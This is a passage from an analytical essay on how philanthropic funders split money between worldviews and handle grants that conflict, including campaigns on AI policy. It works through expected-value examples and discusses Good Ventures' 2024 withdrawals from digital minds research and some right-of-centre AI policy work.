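Another argument is based on fairness. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares a large donor to a group of friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to split the winnings. People with different values who didn't know which of them would become rich might agree that whoever did would give something to the others' causes. By Karnofsky's numbers, the rich one could do only about half as much for their own cause, but the others would gain far more than the rich one lost.

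Karnofsky recommends this approach to large funders that are very uncertain, but not to someone who gives $100,000 a year or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

The total of 14 comes from adding up the results, so it assumes that no project damages another. This is usually reasonable for very different causes, since a grant for malaria nets doesn't undo work to get hens out of cages. The assumption is riskier within AI safety, where many grantees want to influence the same companies and laws. If two of the nine weaker projects cancelled each other out, the total would fall to 12 and the funder would have wasted $20m.

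### Agreements between worldviews

In 2018 Karnofsky described how Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into "buckets", each of which would judge grants by the standards of one worldview. Buckets focused on the long-term future would probably get at least half the money. Others would focus on helping people, or people and animals, within a few decades. The funders of Good Ventures would decide the final amounts.

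He suggests imagining each worldview as a person with their own goals, who can make deals with the others. For example, the long-term buckets might receive extra money if the risk of a permanent collapse of civilisation proved to be above a certain level, and give some up if it proved to be below another. He also proposes "fairness agreements", under which the funder honours deals the worldviews would have made before anyone knew which causes had the best opportunities.

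A related principle could help a funder decide which side should give way. Karnofsky thinks a funder should take an unusually good opportunity under one worldview if that means giving up only a modest, ordinary amount of good under another. In his example, a treatment for a rare disease improves two million years of human life for $1m. He would pay for it even if the same money would do an estimated two and a half times as much good in cage-free campaigns, because the campaigns will offer plenty of similar opportunities. Similarly, if a welfare group had a rare chance to shape a law, and a control laboratory would only need to postpone some routine tests, the laboratory should probably give way.

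Karnofsky's deals are about how much money each worldview gets, but a deal could also keep one worldview's grants from damaging another's work. Suppose a funder has a welfare bucket and a safety bucket, and plans to spend $1m from the welfare bucket on a campaign for a complete ban on deceiving AI models. It could instead spend that money on winning smaller protections that wouldn't affect control research, such as letting AI systems leave conversations. In return for the switch, the funder would move $300,000 from the safety bucket to other welfare projects.

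| What the welfare bucket does | Value to the welfare bucket | Value to the safety bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns for a complete ban | 8 | −12 |
| Campaigns for smaller protections | 6 | 0 |
| Campaigns for smaller protections and gets $300,000 | 9 | −2 |

The deal is better than the ban campaign by both buckets' measures. The buckets can rest on different views about whether AI models have interests, and even use different scales of value, because the funder compares numbers only within each column.

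The weakness is that the welfare bucket's team could threaten to run a campaign it never planned. Within one organisation, a manager who knows what both teams were planning should be able to prevent this, but it would be harder between two funders.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) examines deals that are possible because people have different moral views. In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity supporting it. The two gifts would roughly cancel out. Both donors also like Oxfam and would rather see $2,000 go to it than $1,000 to each side, so they agree to give their money to Oxfam instead.

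The amounts don't have to match. If Christopher were planning to give $10,000, they could each redirect $1,000 and he could still give the other $9,000 to the gun control charity. The deal can also work if both donors think their own side's campaigners are better. Suppose each thinks that a dollar does k times as much for their own side as for the other. To each donor, $1,000 for both sides is then worth as much as 1,000 × (1 − 1/k) dollars for their own side alone. Let r be the value of a dollar to Oxfam compared with a dollar to their own side. The deal is worth making if

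2r > 1 − 1/k

In Ord's example k is 2, so Oxfam must be more than a quarter as good as the donor's own campaign. The right-hand side never rises above 1, however large k is. So even a donor who thinks the other side's money achieves nothing should accept if Oxfam is more than half as good.

Ord accepts that opposed campaigns may have useful side effects, such as a better-educated public or more nuanced regulation, though they may also make politics more partisan. He expects these effects to be small compared with the value of the donations, so opposing donors can often find a charity that both consider better.

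Trust is the main practical obstacle. Each donor needs to know that the other redirected the money and would have given it to the campaign without the deal. The law can also be an obstacle. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the matched money to charity. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission for advice on the rules, but the commissioners split 3–3, and the site went offline before arranging any trades.

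A funder that pays for both sides doesn't have to trust another funder, because it controls both grants and can cancel them to pay for something else. Two separate funders would have to negotiate that change, but they are likely to deal with each other again, which gives them a reason to be honest.

### Campaigns that cancel out

Consider again the two campaigns for and against merging the most advanced American AI development into a single national project. Suppose the campaign for the merger is worth +10 if the merger is a good idea and −10 if it is a bad one. The campaign against it is worth the reverse, and the two are equally strong. A funder that is 60% confident in the merger would value them as follows:

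- For the merger: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Against the merger: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2
- Both: 2 − 2 = 0

Paying for both campaigns costs twice as much as paying for the first alone and achieves less. But even the campaign for the merger may be a poor choice if the money has better uses. Suppose the same sum would be worth 3 if spent on an uncontroversial project, such as better security at AI companies.

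| How the funder spends its two grants | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Both campaigns | 0 |
| The campaign for the merger and one uncontroversial project | 5 |
| Two uncontroversial projects | 6 |

If p is the funder's confidence that the merger is good, the campaign for it is worth 20p − 10, which is above 3 only if p is above 65%. At 60%, the funder should refuse both campaigns, as Ord's donors do.

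A careful funder could still pay for both campaigns by accident if a different investigator scores each one. If one investigator is 60% confident that the merger is good and the other is 60% confident that it is bad, each gives their preferred campaign a 2, and the pair seems worth 4. SFF's separate tracks could produce the same result, and so could worldview buckets with no deals between them. The simplest precaution is to have each investigator score both campaigns. Each will then give one of them a negative score, which will show the funder that the two are opposed.

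### Reasons to pay for both anyway

A funder might hope that two well-funded campaigns will help lawmakers to reach the right decision. Let q be the chance that they do, whichever side is right. Instead of cancelling out, the two campaigns are then worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

Funding both sides is worth more than funding one, which is worth 2, only when q is above 60%, that is, when the debate is more reliable than the funder's own judgement. If lawmakers choose correctly 70% of the time, the pair is worth 4, but the extra 2 still has to justify the cost of a second grant.

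Funders can't easily tell whether a lobbying contest is this reliable. Lawmakers may side with whoever has better contacts, and AI companies may spend far more than either grantee. Paying for independent analysis or public debates would probably improve the decision more cheaply than funding two campaigns.

The funder could also try to find out which side is right before it supports either. Suppose a study would identify the right side 80% of the time. A funder that then backed that side could expect

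0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6

compared with 2 if it acted on its present beliefs. The study is therefore worth up to 4. A study that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because the funder can already do that well without it.

Finally, if other donors already fund one side heavily, a funder could improve the debate by supporting only the neglected side.

### Bets on different problems

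These calculations don't apply to two projects that address different dangers. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that the main danger from AI is loss of control and a 40% chance that it is people seizing power. The funder can pay for control research, audits for secret loyalties, or both. Each project is worth 10 if it addresses the main danger and nothing otherwise.

| | Likelier side only | Other side only | Both |
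|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns for and against the merger | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Control research and audits | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The funder gets 10 from the second pair whichever danger turns out to be the main one. If it instead doubled its grant for control research, raising that project's value from 10 to 12, it could expect only 0.6 × 12 = 7.2.

Karnofsky's argument for diversification applies to research on different dangers, because a project that studies the wrong danger wastes its own budget without setting back the other project. It doesn't apply to campaigns for opposing policies. A campaign for the wrong policy does as much harm as its rival would do good, so people with opposing worldviews would agree to spend the money on something else if they could make a deal.

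Only some welfare projects conflict with control research, so both types can occur between the same two fields. A funder therefore has to look at what each grant will do, even if it has decided to support both fields.

### What Coefficient Giving has funded

In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at what was then Open Philanthropy, publicly answered what he considered misconceptions about its AI grants. He said that its AI teams spent almost no time advocating specific policies and instead recommended grants to many people and organisations who developed, debated and promoted policy ideas. These grantees very often disagreed with each other and often promoted different policies, some of them nearly opposite. Open Philanthropy had also directed money to hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic assumptions, including some who doubted that AI could cause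 a global catastrophe.

But Muehlhauser said that most of the AI funding had gone to training people and to basic research, such as Epoch AI's work on trends in AI, rather than to policy campaigns. He explained that Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the risks were, when they might arrive, what could reduce them, and whether loss of control or concentration of power was the greater worry. This is sensible under such uncertainty, because a funder that is only slightly more confident in one policy than in its opposite gains little from campaigning and a lot from learning more.

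Funding training doesn't remove the problem entirely, because people trained with the same donor's money may later campaign against each other, though they should be better informed by then.

Muehlhauser's account shows that Open Philanthropy tolerated grantees that opposed each other, but not that anyone chose to fund both sides of a particular dispute to improve the debate. The grants to opposing groups could also have come from separate decisions by staff who disagreed, as he said they often did. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published its reasons for supporting any specific pair of AI groups that wanted opposite policies.

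The best-documented case of Open Philanthropy supporting political opponents is its former work on criminal justice reform. Most of the groups it supported there seem to have leaned left, but in 2021 it also supported the Nolan Center for Justice, part of the American Conservative Union. These groups would disagree about many things, but the programme supported them because they all wanted to reform criminal justice. The grants probably helped each other, since politicians from both parties could then hear the case for reform from people they trusted. A funder can support left-wing and right-wing groups on AI in the same way, provided they want compatible policies.

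### What Good Ventures refused

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default. It said its leaders had taken on too many areas and wanted to concentrate on those they believed in more and had time to engage with. Good Ventures, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and it said this was not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work.

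The announcement didn't list the affected areas, but Open Philanthropy gave one example, research on whether digital minds, such as advanced AI systems, could matter morally. Its staff had wanted to explore this new area, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. So in this case Good Ventures seems to have declined to start a programme rather than closed one.

The change still affected people already working on the subject. A representative of Rethink Priorities said it had cost the organisation significant funding for research on digital sentience, but called this a speculative estimate and gave no amount. The loss was clearer in its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Good Ventures had supported much of that work over the previous 18 months before leaving both areas.

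There is little evidence that Good Ventures refused to fund digital minds research to protect its AI safety grants. In an online discussion, Dustin Moskovitz first wrote that such research could make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. That would be a mild case of undercutting, in which one field makes another harder to explain. But he withdrew the comment because he felt readers had misunderstood it. He added that he hadn't meant to argue against the research, that he thought digital minds deserved moral concern, and that he hoped another funder would support the research.

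Most of his other comments were about a donor's non-financial burdens, including stress and the demands on attention and political influence. He also felt responsible for what his grantees did. Nobody at Good Ventures appears to have said that welfare research would interfere with control research, so this refusal isn't an example of a funder choosing between the two.

Moskovitz had also considered letting an independent organisation make some of the grants with his money, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work, but local people associated him with the attorney anyway. In 2026 he nevertheless gave money to SFF's main round and Lightcone Commons, where other people evaluate the applications.

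Good Ventures has since softened its position. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures would now consider recommendations, case by case, on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Open Philanthropy didn't regard this as a huge change in practice, because by then it was working with more donors.

### The dispute over right-of-centre policy work

Muehlhauser confirmed in 2024 that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and said they excluded far less than critics claimed. Good Ventures still supported many grantees who worked with Republicans, for example through the Horizon fellowships, which place people in policy jobs. He also thought work aimed at conservatives was especially urgent, because most people in AI governance leaned left.

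Oliver Habryka thought that Muehlhauser was playing down how much had changed.

| Question | Habryka's view | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does Good Ventures' reluctance reduce funding for right-of-centre work? | Yes. Other funders reject most of the grants that Open Philanthropy refers to them, so founders have a strong reason to avoid such work. | Such work has consistently found funding. Promising projects are in short supply, and money is not. |
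| Is Open Philanthropy good at finding these projects? | No. It doesn't know most of the people who could do the work, and was slightly unhelpful to one or two projects. | Those people should apply. The projects it didn't help were probably not strong enough. |
| How much of the giving that Open Philanthropy influences comes from Good Ventures? | 95% or more. | That is wrong, including for AI governance. |
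| Does a missing recommendation show what the staff think? | It largely did until 2023, but no longer does. | It never did. Staff often disagree, and they don't decide by majority vote. |

Both men had an interest in the outcome. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had lost its funding from Good Ventures, and Muehlhauser was defending his employer. Neither published the figures that would settle the matter.

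Habryka and Muehlhauser may disagree less about the 95% figure than it seems. Habryka put Good Ventures' giving on Open Philanthropy's advice at about $600m a year. If that was 95% of the total, other donors gave about $32m. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had helped to move "tens of millions" from other donors to work on global catastrophic risks in the past year. If this was $30m, Good Ventures' share was about 95%. If it was $90m, the share was 87%, and counting other donors' gifts to other causes would lower it further. Habryka also wanted to leave out money that those donors would have given anyway, which would raise the share. He accepted that the share could be substantially lower in AI governance.

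Their claims about referrals are also compatible. Muehlhauser agreed that other funders turned down most recommendations, but said that the grantees often found money in the end. Suppose Open Philanthropy refers a project to five funders who decide independently, and each has a 20% chance of accepting. The chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

This is the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse, and here it helps the applicant. Real funders often share preferences, so the true chance is probably lower.

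The disagreement about whether money or projects are scarce is harder to resolve. If founders expect a refusal, they won't start organisations, and a funder looking for proposals will see a shortage of good ones. Muehlhauser's observation could therefore be accurate even if Habryka is right about the cause. Muehlhauser said that millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were available for this work. A donor could test Habryka's explanation by publicly committing a specific sum to the work and seeing whether stronger applicants came forward.

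None of this shows that right-of-centre projects undercut Good Ventures' other grants. Muehlhauser pointed out that the funder declines the vast majority of opportunities for many reasons, and that most outside guesses about its reasons are wrong.

### Why size matters

A refusal by the largest funder is much harder for other funders to offset. Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the money in Manifund's totals for 2025. If it had withdrawn 5% of its share, the other funders would have had to give about $20m more, a 13% increase, to replace it. If SFF had withdrawn 5% of its $35m, the others could have replaced it by giving about 0.3% more.

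Suppose a funder refuses a project that would really have been worth 10, and let r be the chance that someone else pays for it. The expected loss is

10(1 − r)

The loss is 1 for a small funder with r at 90% and 8 for a dominant funder with r at 20%. A correct refusal by the dominant funder is also more valuable. If the project would have done 10 units of harm, the dominant funder prevents 8 and the small one prevents 1. A large funder should therefore spend more time than a small one deciding whether two grants really conflict.

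A funder also has to consider people who never apply. Habryka believed that Good Ventures' decisions were discouraging work well beyond the areas it had left, because people were trying to guess what else it might dislike. Moskovitz accepted that there might be a chilling effect, said he hadn't intended one, and offered to try to reduce it. People would have to guess less if the funder stated clearly and publicly what it won't support and why. One commenter argued that openness matters most for a funder this large, because people choose careers partly based on whether anyone will pay for the work.

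Grantees also need time to adjust. In 2018 Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably reduce its budget for a cause gradually over several years. When Good Ventures left its sub-causes in 2024, Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise.

### Did other funders fill the gaps?

Other funders have filled some of the gaps, but nobody has published enough figures to say how much of the money they replaced.

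| Area | Good Ventures' position | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Not planning to fund it in 2024, open to it since October 2025 | Longview Philanthropy's Digital Minds Fund and Macroscopic |
| Farmed invertebrates | Left in 2024 | The Navigation Fund promised to support Rethink Priorities' work on insects through 2026 |
| Wild animals | Left in 2024 | Some of Rethink Priorities' projects still had no secure funding months later |
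| Some right-of-centre AI policy work | Declined in 2024, open to a wider range since October 2025 | Other donors whom Open Philanthropy advises |

Macroscopic's $30m for 2025 covered all its work on AI safety, so the share that went to AI welfare is unclear from that figure. Longview's fund is private. Rethink Priorities said after the change that it had raised some replacement money for digital sentience but had no long-term commitments. These amounts also have no obvious baseline, since Good Ventures had never had a digital minds programme.

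Open Philanthropy helped find replacement funders. By late 2024 it was regularly advising more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks, and some of the money it helped to move went to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) describes a major change in Open Philanthropy's direction as Good Ventures approached its intended level of spending.

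Replacing withdrawn funding should be easier in 2026 if Manifund's estimates are roughly right. Funders other than Coefficient Giving gave about $160m in 2025 and may give about $850m in 2026. If Coefficient Giving withdrew 5% of its expected $1bn, the others could cover the $50m with about 6% of their money, compared with 13% a year earlier. But some of that $850m comes from Moskovitz, and the new donors may not want to support work he has declined.

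New donors can also disappear. Moskovitz recalled that when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX began funding similar causes, he felt the field was finally getting a real variety of donors. FTX collapsed in 2022 and its grants stopped. A funder that refuses one side because it expects another donor to pay should ask how long that donor has promised to keep funding that side.
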